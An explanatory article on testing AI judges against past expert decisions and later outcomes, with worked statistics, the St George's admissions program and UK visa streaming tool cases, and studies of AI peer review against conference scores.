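# Checking AI judgements against past expert decisions and later outcomes in peer review, triage, grant selection and regulation

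## How a judgement is checked: past decisions and later outcomes

A retrospective test tries an AI system on cases that experts decided long ago, such as manuscripts submitted to a journal or patients who came to an emergency department. Researchers give the system the information the experts had at the time and compare its judgements with the record. The method is cheap, and it is safe because nobody's treatment or career depends on the answers. It is therefore often the first test a system must pass before a hospital, journal, research funder or drug regulator lets it influence live decisions.

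Researchers can check an AI system's judgement against the past decision that human experts made about the same case, which shows whether the system judges as the experts did. They can also check it against a later outcome, such as a death, a citation count or the withdrawal of a drug, to see whether the system was right. People use the word "accuracy" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

Take an invented patient, a man of 62 who arrives at an emergency department with back pain. The triage nurse, who decides which patients see a doctor first, puts him in the low-urgency queue. Three hours later he collapses from a tear in his aorta, the body's main artery. Years afterwards the hospital runs two AI systems on the notes from his arrival. System A rates him low urgency and System B rates him top urgency. Against the nurse's decision, A is correct and B has made an error. Against the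 outcome, A agreed with the expert and was wrong, while B disagreed and was right. A hospital that had kept only the nurses' ratings would mark B down for the one judgement that might have saved him. (One patient settles little, of course. B may rate everyone with back pain as urgent, and only a count over many cases would reveal it.)

Both standards have faults. Past decisions exist for every case, but they include the experts' mistakes and prejudices (label bias). Later outcomes are closer to what matters, but they often exist only for the cases that experts chose to admit, test, fund or approve (selective labels). Records also often contain a proxy outcome, such as cost instead of illness. The decision itself can change the outcome. A patient whom the nurse rushes to surgery may survive because of the rush, but if the file shows only survival, the urgent rating looks needless.

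When there is more than one expert, "what the experts decided" can mean several things. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies in which language models grade medical material, cites one model that agreed with at least one expert at a rate of 0.83, but with the majority of the experts at only 0.51.

### Measures for scores and for verdicts

When judgements are scores, the usual measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. Rank correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks (best, second best and so on), which suits a funder who needs only the order of the proposals. Adding the same amount to every score in one set changes neither measure. A system that gives every manuscript two points more than the reviewers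 did therefore correlates perfectly with them, but with a fixed pass mark it would accept too many papers.

Yes-or-no verdicts need other measures. The obvious one, the share of cases the system gets right, can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 100 of them turn out to need urgent care, a base rate of 10%.

| | Needed urgent care | Did not need it | Total |
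|---|---|---|---|
| System's rating: urgent | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| System's rating: not urgent | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 70 + 810 = 880 patients, so its raw accuracy is 88%. A rule that rates nobody as urgent is right about 900 patients, so its accuracy is higher, at 90%, even though it misses every urgent patient.

Sensitivity and specificity distinguish the system from the rule that rates nobody as urgent. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing urgent care who are rated urgent. In the table, the system has a sensitivity of 70% (70 of 100), and the rule has a sensitivity of zero. Specificity is the share of patients not needing urgent care who are rated non-urgent, which is 90% (810 of 900) for the system and 100% for the rule. When few patients need urgent care, even a low error rate among the rest can produce many false alarms. Of the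 160 patients whom the system rates urgent, only 70 (44%) needed urgent care. The other 90 are the 10% of the 900 non-urgent patients whom it rated wrongly.

Cohen's kappa is a single number that corrects for lopsided verdicts. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce if both parties handed out their verdicts at random, each at its usual rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

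In the table, the system rates 16% of patients as urgent, and 10% actually are. Chance agreement is therefore 0.10 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.772, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.772) / 0.228, or about 0.47. For the rule that rates nobody as urgent, observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference with real experts too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists checked whether individual points in reviews of Nature-family papers were correct. On 568 points from human-written reviews, they agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.12. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, because the scientists judged most points correct.

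The low kappa does not quite prove that the raters were guessing, because kappa becomes erratic when nearly every item gets the same rating. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI summaries of court judgments, gives this warning about its own data. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.81 for the same 568 points. When two respectable measures differ this much, it is sensible to look at the underlying counts.

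Many systems give a risk instead of a verdict. For these systems, calibration matters, meaning how closely the stated risks match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the condition. A system can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every risk from a well-calibrated system would keep the patients in the same order but make their risks too low.

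These figures are all averages, which can hide much worse results for one group. Suppose that 80 of the 100 urgent patients in the table speak the hospital's main language and 20 do not, and that the system catches 64 of the 80 and 6 of the 20. Overall sensitivity is still 70%, but it is 80% for the first group and 30% for the second. Error rates by group are the same measures calculated separately for each group.

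### The agreement ceiling

Two competent reviewers of the same manuscript often disagree. Such disagreement sets an agreement ceiling, which is the highest agreement with a single expert that any judge could reach. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* applied this old idea to factory foremen, whose ratings of workers were too unreliable for any aptitude test to correlate highly with them.

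The derivation needs only a simple model of a score, which Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, sets out for the marking of essays. Write one expert's score for a case as

X = T + e

Here T is the score that the case would get on average from a large pool of experts, and e is the individual expert's error on that case, from fatigue, say, or carelessness. Assume that the errors average zero, are equally large for all experts, and have no relation to T or to one another. The variance of a score (its spread, in squared units) is then Var(T) + Var(e). Two experts' scores have only T in common, so their covariance is Var(T), and the correlation between them is

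r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

Now replace one of the experts with a perfect measure of T. Its covariance with the remaining expert is still Var(T), but it has no error of its own, so its standard deviation is only √Var(T). Its correlation with the expert is

Var(T) / (√Var(T) × √(Var(T) + Var(e))) = √r

If two experts correlate at 0.25, the ceiling is √0.25 = 0.5. Suppose, for example, that T has a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 3. A score then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the perfect measure correlates with it at 1/2. An AI system that correlates at 0.40 with a single expert in such a field is at 80% of the ceiling and well above the 0.25 expected from a second expert. A result clearly above the ceiling is reason to suspect leakage, because the system could hardly match one expert's random errors unless its material contained some trace of that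 expert's answer.

The formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent. T is whatever the experts have in common, so the formula cannot separate merit from a prejudice that they all hold. Suppose that half of the variance of T comes from the real quality of a manuscript and half from an unrelated shared liking for famous universities. The experts still correlate at 0.25 and the formula still gives 0.5. But a perfect measure of either quality or the university's fame alone correlates with an expert at only √0.5 / 2, or about 0.35. A judge has to reproduce both to reach 0.5, so an unprejudiced system scores lower on agreement than one that shares the experts' prejudice. Uto makes a related point, that biases in the same direction can put the ceiling for an ideal model below the one in the formula.

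The highest correlation an AI can be expected to reach with the standard rises when the standard is the average of several experts' judgements, because their errors partly cancel. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which used people's ratings of how safe street images look, put this ceiling at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people's judgements were averaged to make the standard.

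Authors also use "human ceiling" for a figure below the true maximum. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) correlates each of four raters with the average of the other three, takes the mean, and reports the AI's correlation with the four-rater average as a percentage of that mean. This is a roughly fair comparison with a typical human. But if individual raters correlated with each other at 0.25, the "ceiling" would be about 0.35, while a perfect measure would correlate with the four-rater average at about 0.76, so an AI that scored 100% would have reached less than half of the possible correlation.

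Uto found the same kind of gap in a collection of essays by learners of English. Agreement between two human raters averaged 0.50 on a version of kappa for graded scores, while the highest possible agreement with the raters' average score was estimated at 0.82. A scorer built on BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 0.54, slightly above the human figure but well below the ceiling.

AI agreement with humans seems to rise and fall with agreement among humans. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had sorted texts into categories. In the seven studies where people agreed more with each other, human agreement averaged 0.61, and nearly all the language models' agreement with the humans was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with the humans was between 0.29 and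 0.44. A model's low agreement with experts may therefore be due more to the task than to the model.

The ceiling is an estimate, and sometimes a very uncertain one. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model judges against workers' ratings across occupations, estimates a ceiling of about 0.30 and says this depends on its assumptions. Given the reported uncertainty in the workers' agreement, the ceiling could be anywhere from roughly 0.14 to 0.40.

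### Copies that beat the expert

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons of clinical prediction, in which a professional weighed the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combined it by fixed rules. He concluded that the formulas led to better decisions. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also describes a later analysis of 136 medical and psychological studies, in which the formula was typically at least as accurate as the human, with some exceptions.

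Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula fitted only to an expert's judgements could be more accurate than that expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using each patient's results on a personality questionnaire with 11 scales. The actual diagnosis, psychosis or neurosis, was on file. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scales to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the diagnoses in the fitting, so the formulas lacked the advantage that a formula fitted to outcomes has over a person who seldom learns how cases ended.

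Of these 29 copies, 86% predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist they imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnosis at 0.28 and the typical copy's at 0.31. When the copies were fitted to a tenth of the patients and tested on the rest, 72% still predicted better than their psychologists.

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same profile on two different days may rate it differently, and such variation can only lower accuracy. A formula gives the same answer every time. An equation from earlier work on judgement makes the trade-off exact:

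expert's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is how well the best weighted sum of the scales predicts the diagnosis (0.46 in Goldberg's data), and Rs is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77). G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums (0.68). C covers any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express (0.08). The copy's accuracy is G × Re, or 0.31. For the psychologist, inconsistency reduces this to 0.31 × 0.77, about 0.24, and the insight in the second term adds only about 0.04. The copy is less accurate than the psychologist whenever that insight adds more accuracy than inconsistency removes.

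The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnosis at 0.35, better than the typical copy. A copy of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This fits the explanation, because averaging had already removed most of the noise and left little for a formula to remove.

The copy may contain little of the expert's wisdom. Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported on formulas with random weights, in which only the direction of each factor was sensible. On Goldberg's patients these formulas averaged a correlation of 0.30, almost level with the copies, and equal weights did better than either at 0.34. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which information matters and in which direction it points, but bad at adding it up. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated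 at 0.19 with later ratings by teaching staff, against 0.48 for an equally weighted sum of test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the size of that gap is somewhat uncertain.

In other kinds of judgement, the effect is mostly in the same direction and small on average. Kaufmann and Wittmann gathered 52 judgement tasks and found that the copy did better in 42 of them, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts includes zero.

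The effect can be much larger in modern AI systems. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players rated up to 1,000. When it always played roughly the move it found most probable, the model performed at about 1,500. This amounts to a majority vote among the players in the data, and since weak players blunder in different ways, the vote cancels many of their blunders. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that this way of improving on the experts works as long as their errors are uncorrelated.

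A model that copies experts also repeats the errors they share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a simulation of them will weight it wrongly too. For example, if every member of a committee gives too much credit to a famous university, the model will do so every time, while a human reviewer will sometimes overlook the university's name.

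## A medical school and a visa office that automated their past decisions

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of its applicants without meeting them. Selectors read around 2,500 applications a year, and about 70% of the people they chose to interview received an offer, so most of the selection happened on paper. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, found the reading slow and began writing a program to do it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped the program would be fairer, because selectors were inconsistent and a program would treat every application the same way.

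### Fitting a program to the selectors

Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms and wrote rules to do the same. He kept modifying the program until its gradings matched the panel's, as Lowry and Macpherson describe in *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal. In 1979 the program and the selectors both graded that year's applicants, and the match was 90 to 95%. Lowry and Macpherson call this figure a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum treats it as the share of gradings that agreed. The match is close on either reading. A program that rejected everyone would have agreed with the selectors about 75% of the time. If the figure refers to decisions to interview, and both sides interviewed a quarter of applicants, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.73 and 0.87. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

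The application form did not ask about race, so the program classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surnames and places of birth. Tuning a program to agree with past decisions can easily introduce such a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 applicants have the same grades, and that the selectors interviewed 60 of the 100 with European names and 30 of the 100 with other names. A program that uses only grades must treat all 200 alike, so it agrees with the selectors most often by rejecting everyone, which matches 110 of their decisions. A program that also uses names can accept the first group for interview and reject the second, which matches 130. Agreement rises from 55% to 65%, entirely because the program copies the selectors' treatment of names.

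Franglen knew about these rules. Some staff members noticed them in an internal review, and he assured the reviewing committee that they came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the size of the difference by chance in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and asking him to change two answers for one applicant. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a woman who was not white, which meant rejection because high scores were bad. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the law on racial discrimination. The Commission found that the program added 15 points for a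 non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman, a total of 18, which matches the gap Collier recalled in 2020.

In February 1988 the Commission concluded that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds, contrary to the Race Relations Act 1976. Lowry and Macpherson report that the school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

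### Why the agreement figure was reassuring

The school's administrators took the 1979 comparison as proof that the program could replace the selectors. It seemed to make the same judgements as trusted colleagues, but more consistently. But like Goldberg's models of psychologists, it repeated any errors the selectors shared.

The comparison could not have revealed the unfairness, and it would have made a fairer program look worse. If the selectors would have turned away the same 60 people, and the number of interviews was fixed, a program without the penalties would have invited those 60 and dropped 60 others. It would have disagreed with the selectors on up to 120 more of the 2,000 decisions, lowering its agreement by up to 6 percentage points, for example from 95% to 89%.

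Calculating error rates separately for each group would not have helped either, because a system that copied the selectors perfectly would have an error rate of zero for every group when measured against their decisions.

St George's did have a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing. They also point out that the percentages mean little without the proportion among applicants, which nobody knew because the form did not ask. If 30% of one school's applicants belong to minorities and 12% of its students do, it may be treating them worse than a school where both figures are 5%. The percentages also came from students taking their final examinations in 1982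 to 1984, most of whom would have applied before the program took over, so they are better evidence about the human selectors than about the program.

The comparison suggests that going back to human selectors would not have solved the problem. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities and that St George's was caught only because it had written its discrimination into a program.

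### Traffic lights for visas

Another problem arises when a system's results enter the record that people later use to update or test it. The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, ran such a system from 2015 to 2020. Its "streaming tool" rated each visa application Green for low risk, Amber for medium or Red for high. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, describes how it worked in 2019. The tool was a database that added up scores for the applicant's nationality, for immigration abuses recorded over the previous 12 months among similar applicants, and for details such as occupation, age and travel history.

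An official still made every decision, but the colour affected how they made it. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) found that managers at the Croydon office expected an official to decide 75 Green visitor applications a day or 25 Red ones. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that is 6 minutes for a Green application and 18 for a Red one. By 2019 an official needed a manager's approval to grant a Red application and, in most cases, to refuse a Green one, so agreeing with the colour was less work.

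In January and February 2017, Croydon refused 4% of Green visitor applications, 19% of Amber and 51% of Red. These figures could mean that the tool was good at spotting weak applications, that the colour influenced officials, or both. Bolt warned that officials might look for evidence that supported the colour and give too little weight to the rest (confirmation bias), and that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". The Home Office strongly rejected this. In 2019 Bolt was satisfied that officials did not refuse Red applications automatically, and he watched one official grant two of them. He was less sure that Green applications were getting individual attention, since Croydon was granting 99.5% of them.

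The Home Office kept a list of nationalities that it considered risky and automatically gave applicants with those nationalities a Red rating, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). A nationality could get onto the list by having many "adverse events", which included refused visa applications as well as overstaying and illegal working. Refusals could therefore put a nationality on the list. The Red rating then brought more scrutiny and probably more refusals, which were further grounds for keeping the nationality there.

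### The loop over three rounds

The following numbers are invented, except the refusal rates for each rating, which are rounded from Croydon's. Countries A and B each send 1,000 applications a year, and their applicants are equally honest. Before they have the tool, officials distrust people from A and refuse 120 of them, compared with 50 from B. The tool then rates each country by its adverse events in the previous year, which for now are only refusals: Green for fewer than 100, Amber for 100 to 199, and Red for 200 or more. Officials refuse 5% of Green applications, 20% of Amber and 50% of Red.

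| | Rating of A | Refusals from A | Rating of B | Refusals from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | none | 120 | none | 50 |
| Round 1 | Amber | 200 | Green | 50 |
| Round 2 | Red | 500 | Green | 50 |
| Round 3 | Red | 500 | Green | 50 |

In round 1, A is rated Amber because of its 120 past refusals. Officials examine its applications more closely and refuse 200, which makes A Red in round 2. They then refuse 500, so A is Red again in round 3 and will stay Red until the rules change. The gap has grown from 70 refusals to 450, although the applicants are the same.

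Suppose an analyst tests the tool against the decisions from round 3. Of the 550 refusals, 500 had a Red rating, a sensitivity of 91%. In the year before the tool, flagging everyone from A would have caught 120 of 170 refusals, or 71%. The tool has changed the decisions that the analyst is using to test it, which makes it look as if it has found a real risk and is getting better at detecting it.

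Later outcomes could expose the error if the analyst counts them properly. Suppose 2% of admitted visitors from each country overstay, which is 10 of the 500 admitted from A and 19 of the 950 from B. If the analyst adds refusals to overstays, A has 510 adverse events and B has 69, even though the overstay rates are identical. Outcomes exist only for people who got a visa, so no later event can show that any of the 500 refusals from A was a mistake.

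The example is harsher than the real system in some ways. It assumes that the colour causes the whole difference in refusals, but some Red applications were surely weaker. The tool also weighed many other factors for nationalities not on the list. To measure the colour's effect, the Home Office would have needed a sample of applications that officials decided without seeing the colour.

There is evidence, though, that the Home Office judged the tool partly by whether officials agreed with it. According to internal guidance that Bolt quotes, refusals of Green applications "should be minimal" if staff were refining and using the tool properly. After finding in 2018 that officials had granted 65% of Red applications from India, internal reviewers concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". But officials might equally have refused few Green applications because they were not examining them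 closely.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, challenged the tool in court in 2020. The law allowed the Home Office to examine some nationalities more rigorously if a minister authorised it, so the case depended heavily on whether the tool's ratings also influenced decisions. The claimants argued that the ratings did, and that it was irrational to treat a nationality as high risk because the tool had done so before. In a letter of 3 August, government lawyers denied that the tool was discriminatory but said the Home Office would stop using it while redesigning the process. The Home Office stopped using it on 7 August. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* describes this as the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, but the case ended before a hearing, so no judge ruled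 on the feedback loop or the discrimination claim.

### Does agreement certify prejudice?

The two cases suggest a general argument against validating a system on past decisions. Such a test counts agreement with those decisions as success. If the decisions disfavoured a group for reasons unrelated to merit, and the system can tell who belongs to that group, it will score higher by copying the disadvantage than an otherwise identical system that does not. People who choose the highest-scoring system will therefore tend to choose the prejudiced one, and if they also read the score as a sign of fitness, they will mistake its prejudice for good judgement.

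The weakest premise is that the past decisions were prejudiced, because this needs evidence from outside the test. The Commission supplied that evidence for St George's, but the Home Office disputed it for visas. Researchers have also found prejudice in the scores that Swedish reviewers gave to women's grant applications. The premise that the system can identify the group is easier to satisfy, since a surname and a birthplace were enough at St George's. How much the conclusion matters depends on the size of the fairness penalty compared with the other differences in score. A 6-point penalty will decide between two otherwise similar programs, but not if the fairer program is 20 points better at everything else.

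Using later outcomes instead removes the first premise, but outcomes can also reflect prejudice, as they did in an American algorithm that chose patients for care programmes by their expected costs. Immigration records have a similar weakness. Chai Patel of the Joint Council, quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"* (2020), said that the authorities had targeted particular nationalities for immigration raids. If so, they would have found more offenders of those nationalities.

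The usual reply is that an explicit model makes prejudice measurable and correctable, and St George's is good evidence for this. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. But in the program the bias was a number that a programmer could delete, and Collier could demonstrate it in minutes by changing two answers. Nobody can run the same test on a human selector, who can't forget a form before rereading it with a different name at the top.

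Yet the program did all the initial screening for about four years before anyone outside the school intervened. The committee had seen the rules and accepted them. Evans had raised the matter in 1984, but his manager told him to keep it confidential. The Commission criticised staff who knew about the bias and failed to report it, and recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program contains. Measuring a prejudice helps only if someone with the power to correct it looks at the program and objects. Visa applicants could not check the Home Office's tool themselves, because the Home Office kept its weights and list of nationalities secret.

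Prejudice is also harder to correct when no specific line of code contains it. Deleting applicants' surnames does little if their birthplaces remain. A modern language model has no readable list of penalties, but researchers can repeat Collier's test by changing the names on thousands of files and comparing the verdicts. That would reveal whether the model responds directly to names, but not whether it penalises, for example, the schools that minority applicants tend to attend.

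Correcting a model may not change the decisions much. Narayanan argues more broadly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistics have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people, and that critics should examine the organisation around it. In the visa system, officials made the refusals while working to daily targets, and they had to persuade a manager if they disagreed with the colour rating. The Home Office promised to leave nationality out while it redesigned the process, which would stop a country's past refusals from directly affecting its rating. But anyone refused in 2019 because of a Red rating still has that refusal on file, and any later system that counts an applicant's previous refusals will include it.

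## AI peer review measured against reviewers' scores and conference decisions

Machine-learning researchers have measured how often their own experts disagree, which neither St George's nor the Home Office did. They publish much of their most important work at annual conferences, which have become huge. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, accepted 5,290 (24.5%) and needed 20,518 reviewers. Organisers must find that many volunteers every year, so they have good reason to want an AI system that can review papers.

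### How a conference decides

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how NeurIPS made its decisions in 2021. Authors submitted papers anonymously, and nearly every paper received at least three reviews, each with written comments and an overall score. Authors had a week to respond (the rebuttal), then the reviewers discussed the paper and could change their scores. An area chair, who managed the reviews for a batch of papers, recommended acceptance or rejection, and more senior chairs helped with borderline cases. Most accepted papers get a poster, and a few get a spotlight or a talk (an "oral").

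The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which has made its archive the main source of data for testing AI reviewers. NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors agree to release them, and most journals publish nothing comparable. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, with 134,912 reviews.

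When a reviewer changes a score, the new score overwrites the old one in the archive, so most archived scores come from reviewers who had already read each other's reviews. These reviewers probably agree more than they would have without talking.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers, and did not tell the committees that some papers had a duplicate.

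| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Decisions that differed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Difference expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Committees reject most papers, so two committees can agree on three-quarters of decisions and still disagree on half of the papers that either one accepts. The 2021 figure also counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

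If papers that an area chair marked as borderline are counted as agreements, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. They agreed least on which papers to choose for talks or spotlights. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common.

Huang estimates from the public scores that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of ICLR papers, with no clear trend over nine years. The same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 experiment, where the actual figure was 26.6%, so the true ICLR figure may be somewhat higher.

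Individual reviewers vary more than committees. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each 2014 score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see in the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness or generosity (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). After correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. Two reviewers' scores should therefore correlate at about 0.5. The agreement ceiling, the highest correlation an AI could be expected to reach with one reviewer's scores, is then about √0.5, or 0.71.

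### Did the scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

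The result for accepted papers is a little less damning than it looks, because the committee had chosen those papers largely for their high scores. Their scores therefore covered a narrow range, which weakens any correlation. The figure for rejected papers is also incomplete, because the search did not find 584 of them, and many of these probably had few or no citations.

Citations are also a doubtful measure of a paper's worth. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations miss uses in industry and public policy. A flawed paper on a fashionable subject may attract far more citations than a correct proof in a small field. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is because clear writing makes reviewers confident and attracts readers. Acceptance itself draws attention to a paper,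 so comparing the citations of accepted and rejected papers partly measures the effect of the decision.

Testing an AI reviewer against citations adds the problem of leakage. The training data of a language model built after 2014 probably includes many later papers that cite the successful ones, so the model may recognise a famous paper instead of judging it. A fair test needs papers newer than the training data, but their citations take years to accumulate, and by then the model will probably be out of use. This is one reason researchers mostly compare AI reviewers with human scores and decisions.

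### How closely AI scores match human scores

In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng describe a reviewing tool that searches for related work and then scores a paper on seven aspects, such as originality and soundness. They used 150 submissions to ICLR 2025 to fit a formula that converts the seven scores into an overall score like a human reviewer's. On 147 other submissions, the rank correlation between the AI score and one human score was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human scores. Jiang and Ng took this as a sign that the tool was "approaching human-level performance".

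*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results for two general-purpose models from late 2025. Across all of ICLR 2026, pairs of human scores for the same paper correlated at 0.18. On a random sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with human reviewers' scores at 0.26, above the human figure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlated at 0.12, below it. The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.49.

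Sixty papers is a small sample. With the usual margin of error, the correlation between the models could be from 0.27 to 0.66. The correlation with humans could be from about 0.14 to 0.37 for GPT-5.1 and from −0.01 to 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the true ranges are probably wider because each paper contributes several pairs. So the evidence that one model is better than the other is weak.

Human agreement differed surprisingly between the two studies, at 0.41 in one and 0.18 in Baumann and colleagues' study. Part of the reason is probably that Baumann and colleagues used scores from before the rebuttal, when reviewers had not yet discussed the papers. Their "human" scores also seem to include some from AI-generated reviews. A detector flagged 21% of the 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, and the 0.18 is based on 112,180 pairs, about as many as the full set would produce,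 which suggests that the flagged reviews were not removed.

Matching a second human reviewer is a modest achievement, because an AI's scores could in theory correlate with a reviewer's scores more strongly than a second reviewer's do. The ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two human reviewers. If that correlation is 0.41, the ceiling is 0.64, and Jiang and Ng's tool reaches about 66% of it. If the correlation is 0.18, the ceiling is 0.42, and GPT-5.1 reaches about 61% of it.

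In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often human reviewers agree on which of two papers deserves the higher score. They compared pairs of papers submitted to the same conference, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Different reviewers' scores favoured the same paper 61.0% of the time, against 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34.

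Bao and colleagues tested AI judges on research ideas that language models had generated from scientists' own papers, using the scientists' ratings as the standard. Given two ideas, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research picked the one the scientist rated more novel only 43% of the time, and the one rated more likely to be true 55% of the time. A smaller model that they trained on such ratings reached 69% for novelty in biology, which they say exceeds the 61% consistency of human peer reviewers. But the 61% comes from different people scoring different papers, while the 69% comes from predicting how one person compares two ideas, which may be an easier task.

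### Leniency, compressed scores and the pass mark

A correlation does not show whether a model would make sensible decisions to accept or reject papers. In the 60-paper sample, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. Both models had been instructed to keep extremely high standards. With a pass mark of 6, this leniency would lead to the acceptance of a very large number of papers.

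Yamada, Lange and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer to grade papers written by their own AI system (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). It generates five reviews of a paper, and a model acting as area chair then decides whether to accept it. They compared its decisions with ICLR's and reported that it performed on par with humans. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.69 on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the model might have seen in training, and 0.66 on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen. The human committees of NeurIPS 2021 also had a balanced accuracy of 0.66.

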